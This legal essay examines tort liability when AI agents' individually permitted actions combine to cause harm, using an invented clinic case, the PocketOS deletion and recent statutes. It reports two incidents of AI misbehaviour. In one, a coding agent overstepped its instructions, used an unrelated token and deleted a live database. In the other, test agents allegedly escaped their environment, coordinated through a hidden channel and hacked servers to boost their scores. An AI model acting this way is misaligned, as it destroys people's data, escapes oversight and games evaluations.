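# Liability for harm that arises from many separately permissible AI agent actions

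## How allowed steps can add up to harm, and what a tort claim requires

Tort law is the part of civil law that determines when a person who injures another must pay for the injury. Much of it developed from disputes with one wrongdoer, or with a few whose roles in the accident were clear. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as web browsers and databases, make a different kind of dispute more likely. A business may run an agent bought from a vendor, who may have built it on another company's model, and the agent may hand part of its work to agents that belong to strangers. Even if every step stays within its access rights, usage limits and instructions, the steps together can injure someone.

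A step within those permissions may still be unlawful, since a person can follow every written rule and still be careless. Most of the disagreement about who should pay starts from this difference between what is permitted and what is lawful.

### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic uses one server both to answer requests from patients' software and to control its vaccine refrigerator. The server fails above 1,000 requests a minute. The clinic publishes a limit of 60 requests a minute for each visiting agent. One morning, the personal agents of forty patients each send 30 requests in the same minute. The combined 1,200 requests crash the server, the refrigeration control stops, and vaccines worth $120,000 spoil. Vendor X supplied 24 of the agents, which sent 720 requests; vendor Y supplied 12, which sent 360; and vendor Z supplied 4, which sent 120.

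Each agent used half its allowance, and no single vendor's agents would have overloaded the server on their own. Removing any one agent would still have left 1,170 requests, which is too many. The clinic's own arrangements also look poor. Seventeen agents sending the full 60 requests each would have brought the server down, so the published limit never protected it against a busy morning, and the clinic chose to put its refrigerator on the same server.

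### What the clinic would have to prove

The clinic has no contract with X, Y or Z. The vendors may have agreed among themselves, or with their users, who bears which risk, but an outsider generally cannot enforce those terms. The clinic would therefore have to claim in tort, most likely for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care when one owed a duty to take it. In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and company representatives to examine how such claims would work. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which is relevant to its doubts about the case for stricter rules. The resulting paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), sets out the elements of negligence and notes that they are much the same across common-law countries.

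A claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. In Singapore, a court asks whether harm to the claimant was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two parties had a close enough relationship (proximity), and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The group applied this test to its own hypothetical, in which a personal assistant agent hacks a cloud host to fetch its user's data. Members generally agreed that damage was foreseeable but were much less sure about proximity, because a duty to everyone an agent might affect comes close to a duty to the whole world. One possible reply was that vendors intend their products to work at scale and that people already expect them to keep patching security holes. California's general rule, by contrast, makes every person responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature summarised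 it when considering a 2025 bill on AI. A vendor there would therefore probably put more effort into disputing the later elements of the claim.

Breach means falling below the standard of care that the law expects of someone in the defendant's position. The Singapore group found it useful to ask first what each party controlled, and then what it could reasonably have done within that area. A vendor can make its agents stagger their requests or back off when a server slows down, but a patient who asks an assistant to book an appointment can do neither, and cannot see the other thirty-nine agents. It is much harder to say whether a vendor breaches its duty when each of its agents keeps to the published limit, and the clinic's claim may depend on the answer.

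The clinic must next show that the breach caused its loss. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. This is difficult in the forty-agent case because the server would still have failed if any one agent had not acted. Even where the test is easier to meet in principle, the claimant may be unable to prove the facts. Many in the group worried that a claimant could not find out whether a user's instruction, a vendor's code or the model's training had led an agent to act as it did.

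Finally, the claimant must prove and put a figure on damage of a kind that the law compensates, and the damage must not be too remote from the breach. Damage is not too remote if its type was foreseeable, even if the exact way it came about was not. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that loses other people's money by stealing from their accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined theft, but could easily have foreseen financial loss. By the same reasoning, the vendor need not have foreseen that a refrigerator would be involved, provided that the right description of the type of harm is "damage to property from an overloaded server". If the right description is "spoiled medicine", the clinic would find it harder to show that the harm was foreseeable. The paper concedes that the line between the type of harm and the way it came about can be fine. Some members argued that everybody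 who builds or uses an agent has foreseen surprises, because everybody now knows that agents behave unpredictably. This argument would make nearly any loss foreseeable, and the group accepted that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless someone could define the type of harm more narrowly.

If the clinic proves all four elements against more than one party, the court must decide how much each one owes. In some places the clinic could collect the full amount from any one liable party, which could then seek repayment from the others (joint and several liability), while elsewhere each party owes only its own share. The clinic's own carelessness would also reduce what it can recover. If a court put a quarter of the fault on the clinic for its badly chosen limit and its shared server, the most it could recover would fall from $120,000 to $90,000.

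### The parties behind an agent

Three vendors, forty users and one clinic are a simple set of parties. The Singapore group lists seven kinds of actor that may owe money or suffer loss when an agent goes wrong, and a working document annexed to its paper sets out what each does and does not control. These are archetypes, and one company can fill several roles at once.

| Actor | What it controls | What it does not control |
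|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, model design, safety tests, built-in guardrails | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tooling provider | The tool's code, access controls and rate limits | When an agent calls the tool, and for what purpose |
| Platform provider | Terms of use, and which models and applications it hosts | What customers build on the platform |
| System provider | The agent's design, standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How customers use the agent and rely on it |
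| Deployer | Permissions, oversight and use policies inside its own business | Design flaws further up, outages of outside tools |
| End user | The task, the context, any approvals along the way | Design flaws and outages, as for the deployer |
| Third party | Very little | Nearly everything above |

In the clinic case, X, Y and Z are system providers, or vendors, meaning companies that sell an agent or a tool. The patients are end users. The clinic is an unusual third party because it operates a system that agents visit. The group asked whether such operators should guard specifically against agents, for instance with tests that block automated visitors, and thought the answer might depend on whether the operator knew of the agents or wanted them there. A clinic that publishes a rate limit for agents clearly expected some to visit.

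Of the parties on this list, the model developer has the most influence over how an agent tends to behave and knows the least about where it will be used. The deployer knows the setting but can do little about the model. The annex also covers whoever provides or operates the orchestration layer, the software that splits a job into parts and routes each part to a model, a tool or another agent. An agent that does this is called an orchestrating agent, and it matters a good deal for liability because it may choose its helpers while the job is running.

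### Crowds, chains and supplied means

Harm from permitted steps can arise in at least three ways, and the legal difficulty sits in a different place in each.

Many similar small acts together harmed the clinic, though none was enough to do so alone. The main difficulties for a tort claim here are proving causation and showing that any single act was careless.

A chain consists of different acts, usually by different parties, each of which sets up the next. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes the form that worries her most. Company X's agent takes a request and passes part of it to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and harm results from their interaction without any single faulty output. No human picked that combination of agents, and a deployer may not even know which of them worked on its behalf. She argues that this unsettles several doctrines.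 For example, product liability has rules for makers of components, but those rules assume that somebody chose the components in advance.

In other cases, one party supplies the means and another causes the injury. Florida made such an allegation when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot helped users plan several killings. The legal grounds EPIC reports concern deceptive marketing, so the case may never test when a supplier is liable for a user's violence. In tort, that depends heavily on what the supplier knew.

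Real incidents mix these forms. The best-documented chain so far also contains a good deal of supplied means.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of PocketOS's main database to 24 April 2026. A little over thirty hours later, Crane described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked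 for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single command. The volume held the live database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

Several parties had made this possible. The coding agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails for exactly such operations, but the command ran anyway. The model produced the plan inside Cursor's software, under rules that came partly from Cursor and partly from PocketOS. Neither company's published account shows how much of the error came from the model and how much from the software around it.

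Railway's part is easier to see. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and agreed that the token had the widest access possible. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but admitted that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. He also disclosed that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

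PocketOS also contributed to the harm. It kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, although Crane says the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. It also relied on backups that Railway stored in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy it could restore from elsewhere was three months old. Crane blames Railway for calling such copies backups. But a court would probably want to know why a company whose customers could not operate without its records had no recent copy outside Railway.

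Changing almost any one of these things would have prevented the loss or made it small. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have touched the live volume. A two-day delay would have limited the harm to an afternoon of alarm. Nearly everyone here therefore meets the but-for test, which no individual agent meets in the clinic case, and the next question is who was careless and in what proportion.

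The incident is an imperfect example of harm from permitted steps. Railway's system accepted the command as properly authenticated, just as it would have accepted one from an engineer's script, but the agent broke its own instructions by sending it. When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had violated, and he treats the list as a confession. IMDA warns that a model's account of its reasoning is generated text and may not match the process that led to the action. The agent wrote its explanation afterwards, in answer to an angry question, so it deserves at least as much suspicion, and the files, the token and the command are much better evidence.

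Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, but the loss had already disrupted the rental firms that used PocketOS. On a Saturday morning they had customers at the counter and no record of who those customers were, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories and emails. The firms' position is the closest in this case to the clinic's, because they were PocketOS's customers and, so far as the published accounts show, had no dealings with the other companies in the chain.

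### What is already settled

Nobody can sue the agent, so responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. The Singapore group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons, and a judgment against something that owns nothing and cannot answer for itself would be worthless anyway. Officials and courts elsewhere have tended toward the same view. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. In June 2026 a German court held Google, the only company involved in the case, liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the judges regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the argument that users could check the facts for themselves.

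California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

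Vendor Z, whose four agents sent 120 of the 1,200 requests, may not tell a Californian court that its agents acted on their own. It may still argue that the server would have failed without their requests, that nobody could have foreseen a refrigerator on the other end, and that X, Y and the clinic were more to blame. A human defendant could make the same three arguments, and the statute seems meant to remove an excuse peculiar to AI while leaving the rest of tort law unchanged. The boundary between permitted and forbidden arguments looks blurred in one place, because "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do" is very close to "the agent did it by itself", and the section contains no test for telling them apart.

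AB 316 also doesn't allocate liability among several companies, which is Srinivasan's main complaint about it. When three firms' systems interact, the statute denies the excuse to all of them but doesn't specify which should pay or how they should divide the damages. She wants legislators to fill the gap with joint and several liability, proportional shares, or a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent.

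England has no equivalent statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, does not think England needs a special liability regime. Its July 2026 statement does not bind judges. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement relies on existing doctrines such as contract, negligence and product liability. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that, under the statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

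### What has reached the courts

The lawsuits closest to this subject concern events in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, that about 700 joined the attack to look for data that would raise their test scores, and that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST cites AB 316. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

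The hack involved seven hundred agents working together, but it is legally much simpler than the clinic's problem. All the agents were OpenAI's, so the court doesn't need to ask which company's agents did what. Breaking into a server is also wrongful by itself, unlike sending it thirty requests. LASST relies on California's unfair competition law and its computer-access statute rather than on an ordinary tort claim. Hugging Face, the company with the most obvious loss, is not a party, and LASST says it may sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It seeks an order that would stop OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that he hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

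California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit over the same attack and later incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts that reasoning, claimants in ordinary negligence cases will borrow it, because it treats an agent's unexpected act as the predictable result of a company's earlier choices. But these are allegations in a case only weeks old, and the state is seeking penalties and court orders under public-nuisance and unfair-competition law. No judge has yet had to analyse duty, breach, cause and damage.

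The lack of decisions is more awkward because the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The same article reports that experts doubt US law covers agents that go rogue. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In England, the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court wrote in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its introduction to the taskforce's statement, that few cases about AI harm had reached the courts. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no decision anywhere on harm that several companies' agents caused together. Anyone advising the clinic or vendor Z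 would have to argue from older disputes in which the many small contributors were people, factories and firms.

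## Whether each wrongdoer should owe the whole loss or only a share

Suppose the clinic relies on those older disputes and wins. The court finds X, Y and Z all liable and treats the $120,000 of spoiled vaccines as an indivisible harm, meaning a loss that nobody can reasonably split into the parts each one caused. It assigns 60% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 10% to Z, and for now none to the clinic. Y then turns out to be insolvent. The competing rules differ mainly over who must absorb Y's $36,000 share.

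Under joint and several liability, the clinic would probably collect the full $120,000 from X and leave X to pursue the others. Under several liability, each vendor owes only its own share, so the clinic doesn't recover Y's share. Proportional reallocation is a compromise that also starts with separate shares but divides any uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Without Y, 70 points of fault remain, 60 for X and 10 for Z, so X pays six-sevenths of the loss and Z pays one-seventh.

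| Rule | X pays the clinic | Y pays | Z pays the clinic | The clinic loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, with the clinic collecting from X | $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Several | $72,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $102,857 | $0 | $17,143 | $0 |

Had Y been solvent, all three rules would have cost each vendor the same, because X could have recovered $48,000 from Y and Z. The rules would still have differed in who had to sue whom, which matters when lawsuits are slow and expensive. The serious disagreement is over wrongdoers who cannot pay or cannot be found, and AI agents may well make both more common. A two-person company can sell an agent built on a rented model, and the operator of a server may not know who sent a particular visitor.

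### Why the victim should be able to collect everything

An influential American argument for full recovery comes from a dispute over a polluted lake in Texas. C. H. Landers had drained and cleaned the small lake and stocked it with fish. He claimed that around 1 April 1949 a salt-water disposal company's pipeline broke and sent at least 10,000 barrels of salt water over his land and into the lake. He also claimed that, at about the same time, a pipe from a Sun Oil well broke and sent oil and more salt water down a stream that fed the lake. Landers valued the dead fish at $126.15 or more and also sought damages for the loss of the lake.

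Under Texas law at the time, Landers had no way to win. Companies that had acted independently each owed only for the damage they had separately caused, even if nobody could work out how much that was. If Landers sued both companies together, the court would split the case in two. If he sued them one at a time, he would lose each suit because he could not prove which company's salt had killed which fish.

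In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co* (1952), the Texas Supreme Court abandoned the rule that each wrongdoer owed only its own share. The court observed that this rule made an innocent man bear his whole loss so that no wrongdoer would risk paying more than its part. From then on, when separate wrongs combined to cause an injury that nobody could apportion "with reasonable certainty", each wrongdoer would owe all of it. The victim could sue one or all of them, and those he sued could bring in anyone he had left out. The new rule did not extend to damage that only one defendant had caused. Only the disposal company's water had killed trees and grass on its way to the lake, so Sun Oil, the other defendant, owed nothing for those.

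The judges drew on the legal scholar John Wigmore, who had suggested that joint liability began as a way to spare victims an impossible burden of proof. He argued that the burden is just as heavy when the wrongdoers have never met. His reasoning fits AI agents well in one respect, because the companies hold the code, the instructions and most of the records, and so are better placed than an injured outsider to work out among themselves how their systems interacted.

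The argument from access to evidence fits some cases better than others. In a chain like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, the companies could see a good deal of what happened, while the car-rental firms could see almost nothing. In the clinic case, the best record of who sent what is probably the clinic's own server log, and X knows no more about Y's agents than the clinic does. The argument from insolvency applies in both cases. Someone must bear the loss when Y can't pay, and it seems fairer to put it on a careless company than on a victim that did nothing careless.

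In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that American legislators should adopt joint and several liability for cases where two or more parties deployed or used a generative AI system without reasonable care and accidentally caused an indivisible harm. Their argument rests partly on the fact that users tend to be poorer than the companies behind the systems. In their experiment, mock jurors who had blamed the AI itself often moved some of that blame to its user when they learned that an AI cannot be at fault. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the user's share from the company. They concede that it would not help when jurors move the blame to the victim, because the victim's own share is deducted from the damages anyway.

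They also point to precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally make careless defendants pay only their shares, but kept joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. The European Union already applies joint and several liability to companies that are liable for the same defective product, including AI systems. The comparison with pollution is closer in how the harm arises than in how dangerous the conduct is, since thirty web requests are not hazardous in the way toxic waste is. When discharges from several independent sources mix, the person downstream cannot separate them. Landers had this problem, and the clinic might too.

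The proposal leaves a gap when the agents come from different companies. By "deployer", Nguyen and colleagues mean the company that puts the system in front of the public, so X, Y and Z would probably all count. But they leave the split between a deployer and the developer of its model to contract law, reasoning that two corporations can negotiate it. X can negotiate with the company that supplies its model, but it has no opportunity to negotiate with Y and Z, whose agents happened to visit the same server in the same minute.

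### Why each party should owe only its share

In November 1971, Aloysia Wood was driving on the grand prix ride at Walt Disney World when her fiancé, Daniel Wood, rammed her vehicle from behind. A jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and assessed her damages at $75,000. The court ordered Disney to pay $64,500, the 86% that covered its own share and Daniel's. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement* (2006), *Disney v. Wood* made clear to many people how harsh it was to hold one wrongdoer liable for another's share. Florida's highest court upheld the award in 1987 and said that any change to the rule was a matter for the legislature.

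Defenders of joint and several liability can reply that the 1% measures how blameworthy Disney was compared with the others, not how much of the injury it caused. If its carelessness was a cause of the crash, it was a cause of the whole injury. Similarly, the vaccines all spoiled together when the refrigerator lost its controls, so X can't be said to have spoiled only 60% of them.

Another awkward fact about the case is that Aloysia Wood was fourteen times as much at fault as the company that paid her damages, and I find no easy reply to this one.

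Before 1973 she would have recovered nothing, because Florida barred any victim who was even slightly careless. Joint and several liability therefore protected only blameless victims. The courts then began reducing a careless victim's damages in proportion to her fault, but they kept joint and several liability, so careless victims could benefit from it too. In 1986 the legislature partly restored the earlier limit. For lost income, medical bills and similar losses, a defendant would generally owe more than its share only if its fault at least equalled the victim's. Under such a rule, a clinic with 20% of the fault could not make Z, with 8%, pay Y's share.

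A rule that lets victims choose whom to collect from also encourages them to find a rich defendant first and then look for something it did wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that few mock jurors invented fault to trigger the rule, but much of the pressure on a rich defendant comes before trial, when plaintiffs decide whom to sue and defendants decide whether to settle. The better reply to this concern is that wealth alone doesn't make anyone liable, because the clinic must still prove that X was careless and that its carelessness helped cause the loss.

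Full exposure would burden small vendors most. Z might have to pay $120,000 for a tenth of the fault, and its insurer would have to consider Y's finances as well as Z's care. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could slow smaller firms down. They believe that stronger incentives to prevent harm and insure against it would justify this, but they don't estimate the size of the slowdown or the benefit. Several liability, on the other hand, lets Y run a risky business with little money to compensate the people it injures. If Y's business partners might have to pay its share, they would have reason to ask whether it was insured, but X and Z never chose to deal with Y and would have no opportunity to ask.

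Several defendants may also become insolvent at once. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a law firm's briefing for insurers and businesses, warns that a defect in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims. If X, Y and Z all rented that model, the claims that bankrupted Y might also weaken X and Z financially. This increases both the victim's risk under several liability and the burden on the last solvent vendor if each vendor owes the whole loss.

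### Thresholds, caps and reallocation

American legislatures have mostly sought a compromise or moved toward making each wrongdoer owe only a share. Texas has cut back the rule in *Landers*. Under its *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant normally owes only its percentage of the loss. It owes the whole recoverable loss if the jury finds it more than 50% responsible, or if it acted with someone else to commit certain serious crimes and specifically intended harm.

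With X at 60%, a clinic in Texas could still collect all $120,000 from X. Z would owe only $12,000, so X alone would have to cover Y's share. If the jury also assigned 20% of the fault to the clinic and divided the rest among the vendors in the same ratio as before, X would have 48%, Y 24% and Z 8%. X would then be below the threshold, so the clinic would collect $57,600 from X and $9,600 from Z, or $67,200 in all. Of the $52,800 the clinic would lose, $24,000 reflects its own fault and $28,800 is Y's unpaid share, which X would no longer have to cover.

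A threshold also gives X a reason to spread the blame. Texas allows a defendant to ask the jury to assign a percentage of fault to someone outside the lawsuit. In the original example, X needs to shift only ten percentage points, and it might name the developer of its model. A finding against an absent party does not make that party pay, so the clinic would lose the developer's share unless it had sued the developer too. In Texas, the absent party can even be an unknown criminal. Florida's highest court, however, refused to let the jury assign any fault to the gunman in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), in which a person shot in a Wal-Mart car park sued the store and its landlord over poor security. If an unidentified hacker had taken over X's agents, the choice between the Texas and Florida approaches could determine most of what the clinic recovered.

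From 1999, Florida used a complicated compromise in which a defendant's liability depended on its percentage of fault and on whether the victim was also at fault. If the victim was blameless, a defendant 9% at fault owed only its share, while one 10% at fault could owe up to $500,000 in economic damages beyond its share. Under those rules, Z would have owed $10,800 at 9% and as much as $120,000 at 10%. A jury is unlikely to be able to measure carelessness precisely enough to justify that difference.

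The Florida Senate's staff analysed a 2006 bill that proposed to remove most of this. They warned that victims might collect less of what courts awarded them, and that some might turn to the government for help. The statute that the Florida Senate now publishes requires courts to enter judgment by percentage of fault, not by joint and several liability. FindLaw's *Florida Statutes Title XLV. Torts § 768.81. Comparative fault* shows that, under the 2025 text, anyone more than 50% at fault for their own harm recovers nothing, except in medical cases. Texas has a similar bar. A clinic that put its refrigerator on a public server and set a limit that could not protect it would run a real risk of recovering nothing under these rules.

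Proportional reallocation avoids most of these cliffs. Nguyen and colleagues collect examples of it, including *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent defendants had 10% and 40% of the fault. The court divided the loss between them 20 to 80, as though the insolvent party had never taken part. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, which they also cite, a plaintiff who had driven carelessly bore part of the missing share. If the clinic had 20% of the fault and a court took the same approach, the clinic would bear $7,579 of Y's $28,800, X would bear $18,189 and Z $3,032.

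This seems the fairest of the rules when one party in three can't pay. But if X also vanished and the clinic was blameless, Z would again owe $120,000 for 10% of the fault. A cap on how much extra a minor party can owe would prevent that, and the US securities statute that Nguyen and colleagues cite has one. The clinic would then bear any loss above the cap.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

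Colorado has written relative fault into a statute about automated decisions. The statute, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI Act and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The date also depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

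The liability section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers claims under state anti-discrimination law in which an automated tool materially influenced an important decision about someone. Suppose an employer uses a developer's screening tool and unlawfully rejects an applicant. The court must divide fault between the employer and the developer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for.

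Although the section's heading contains the words "no joint and several liability", its text only avoids creating new liability of that kind and does not change what existing law permits. If the developer was 70% at fault and went bankrupt, whether the applicant could collect that 70% from the employer would depend on Colorado's other laws. The statute also does not allow courts to assign part of the liability to the applicant unless existing law already does.

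Supporters of shares can fairly cite Colorado's statute as a recent legislative choice in their favour. It gives less guidance for the clinic, because an employer and its software supplier know each other, have a contract and are easy to find, and because the statute does not cover spoiled vaccines.

### Recovering from the other wrongdoers

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others who are liable. American law was slow to allow this. According to the Florida Supreme Court's *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales*, Florida first allowed contribution among joint wrongdoers in 1975. The court had found no fair reason to divide fault between a victim and the defendants but not among the defendants.

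Contribution weakens the objection to full liability but does not remove it. Suppose the clinic collects all $120,000 from Z. Z can recover X's $72,000 but nothing from Y, so it bears $48,000. If the law also makes X bear its part of Y's missing share, Z recovers $102,857 from X and bears $17,143, the same as under proportional reallocation. But Z must first pay the full $120,000 and then sue X. IMDA's working group worried that contribution proceedings over AI agents would take a long time because the technical evidence is complex, and a small vendor might go out of business while waiting.

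In Texas, a defendant has no right of contribution against anyone who has settled with the victim, so X has a reason to settle early and for a small sum. The court deducts X's payment from what the clinic can recover, but Z cannot make X contribute more.

In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 governs contribution claims. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS Trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an AI developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it owes the patient a duty it cannot delegate. It can pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer. Such duties are rare, and the clinic could not assume that X owed it one.

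### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies often decide in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for a liability, while a disclaimer is meant to prevent liability from arising. Clyde & Co reports that the UK taskforce expects contracts to remain the most important way to allocate losses within an AI supply chain. A model developer may, for example, disclaim responsibility for a customer's particular use of the system and require the customer to test and supervise it.

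These terms normally change who bears the final cost without changing what an injured outsider can claim. Suppose X's terms make each user reimburse X for anything the user's agent does. The clinic never agreed to those terms, so it can still collect $72,000 from X under several liability. X could then try to recover $3,000 from each of the 24 patients whose agents it supplied, even though those patients had only asked an assistant to deal with a clinic. A court might refuse to enforce such a term against consumers. In Singapore, for instance, legislation limits disclaimers in some cases. IMDA's group feared that without such limits, every company in the chain could disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user to bear the loss.

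A disclaimer can still hurt an outsider indirectly. The group thought that disclaiming responsibility might count against a company owing a duty of care, or might narrow that duty. X could therefore cite its terms in arguing that it owed the clinic a narrower duty or none, even though the clinic never signed them.

Companies can agree by contract to divide the loss among themselves differently from their shares of fault. In Texas, a right to indemnity prevails over the statute's rules on contribution. If X's model supplier had promised to cover X's liabilities, X could pass on the whole $120,000, provided the supplier was solvent. In discrimination cases, Colorado generally does not let a developer or deployer use a contract to shift the cost of its own discriminatory conduct to the other, though both can still buy insurance. A developer that met its statutory duties may also keep an indemnity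 for uses it never intended or provided for.

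## The view that one party in the chain should pay first

The rules on shares matter only after a court has found several parties liable, which may take years of argument over whose agent did what. Some lawyers and legislators want to avoid most of that argument by naming a payer in advance. The victim would claim from that party, usually without proving carelessness, and the payer could then try to recover from others in the chain.

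A company that knows it will have to pay can prepare in ways that an injured outsider cannot. It can buy insurance and raise its prices. The clinic lost $120,000 in a morning, but a vendor with 10,000 customers that expects one loss of that size a year could cover it by charging each customer $12 more a year. The company can also refuse to let its agents deal with agents whose makers take poor precautions.

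The idea has support in Washington, at least in outline. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He believes that existing law already does this well enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees and warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Most versions of this view therefore depend on new legislation.

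Supporters disagree about which party should pay first, and their candidates look very different once agents start choosing one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to route work to specialists, and think that agents might eventually find and buy each other's skills without a central orchestrator. They add that accountability is hard to track when so many parties contribute to the result.

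Here is an invented case of that sort. A patient due for surgery on a Thursday uses a personal assistant made by a company, Alder. The assistant finds Birch's booking agent in a public directory and hires it. Birch's agent pays Cedar's agent to send one reminder, telling the patient on Monday, three days before the surgery, to stop taking a blood thinner. The hospital then moves the surgery to the following Tuesday, and Birch's agent accepts the new date. No one tells Cedar's agent about the change, so it sends the reminder on Monday as ordered. The patient stops the medicine five days too early and has a stroke.

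### The manufacturer of a defective product

Europe has the most developed law of this kind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The European Union described liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks fairly.

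Software now counts as a product. The manufacturer is whoever develops it, has it developed, or puts its own name or trademark on it, so a hospital that offered Alder's assistant to patients under its own brand would be a manufacturer too. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is also liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify any of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

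A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after release, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The last factor helps the patient, because Cedar could foresee that other companies' agents would change dates after buying a reminder. A reminder agent that never checks whether the date has changed may well be defective, even if it works perfectly on its own. The patient can't prove a defect just by showing that a better product exists.

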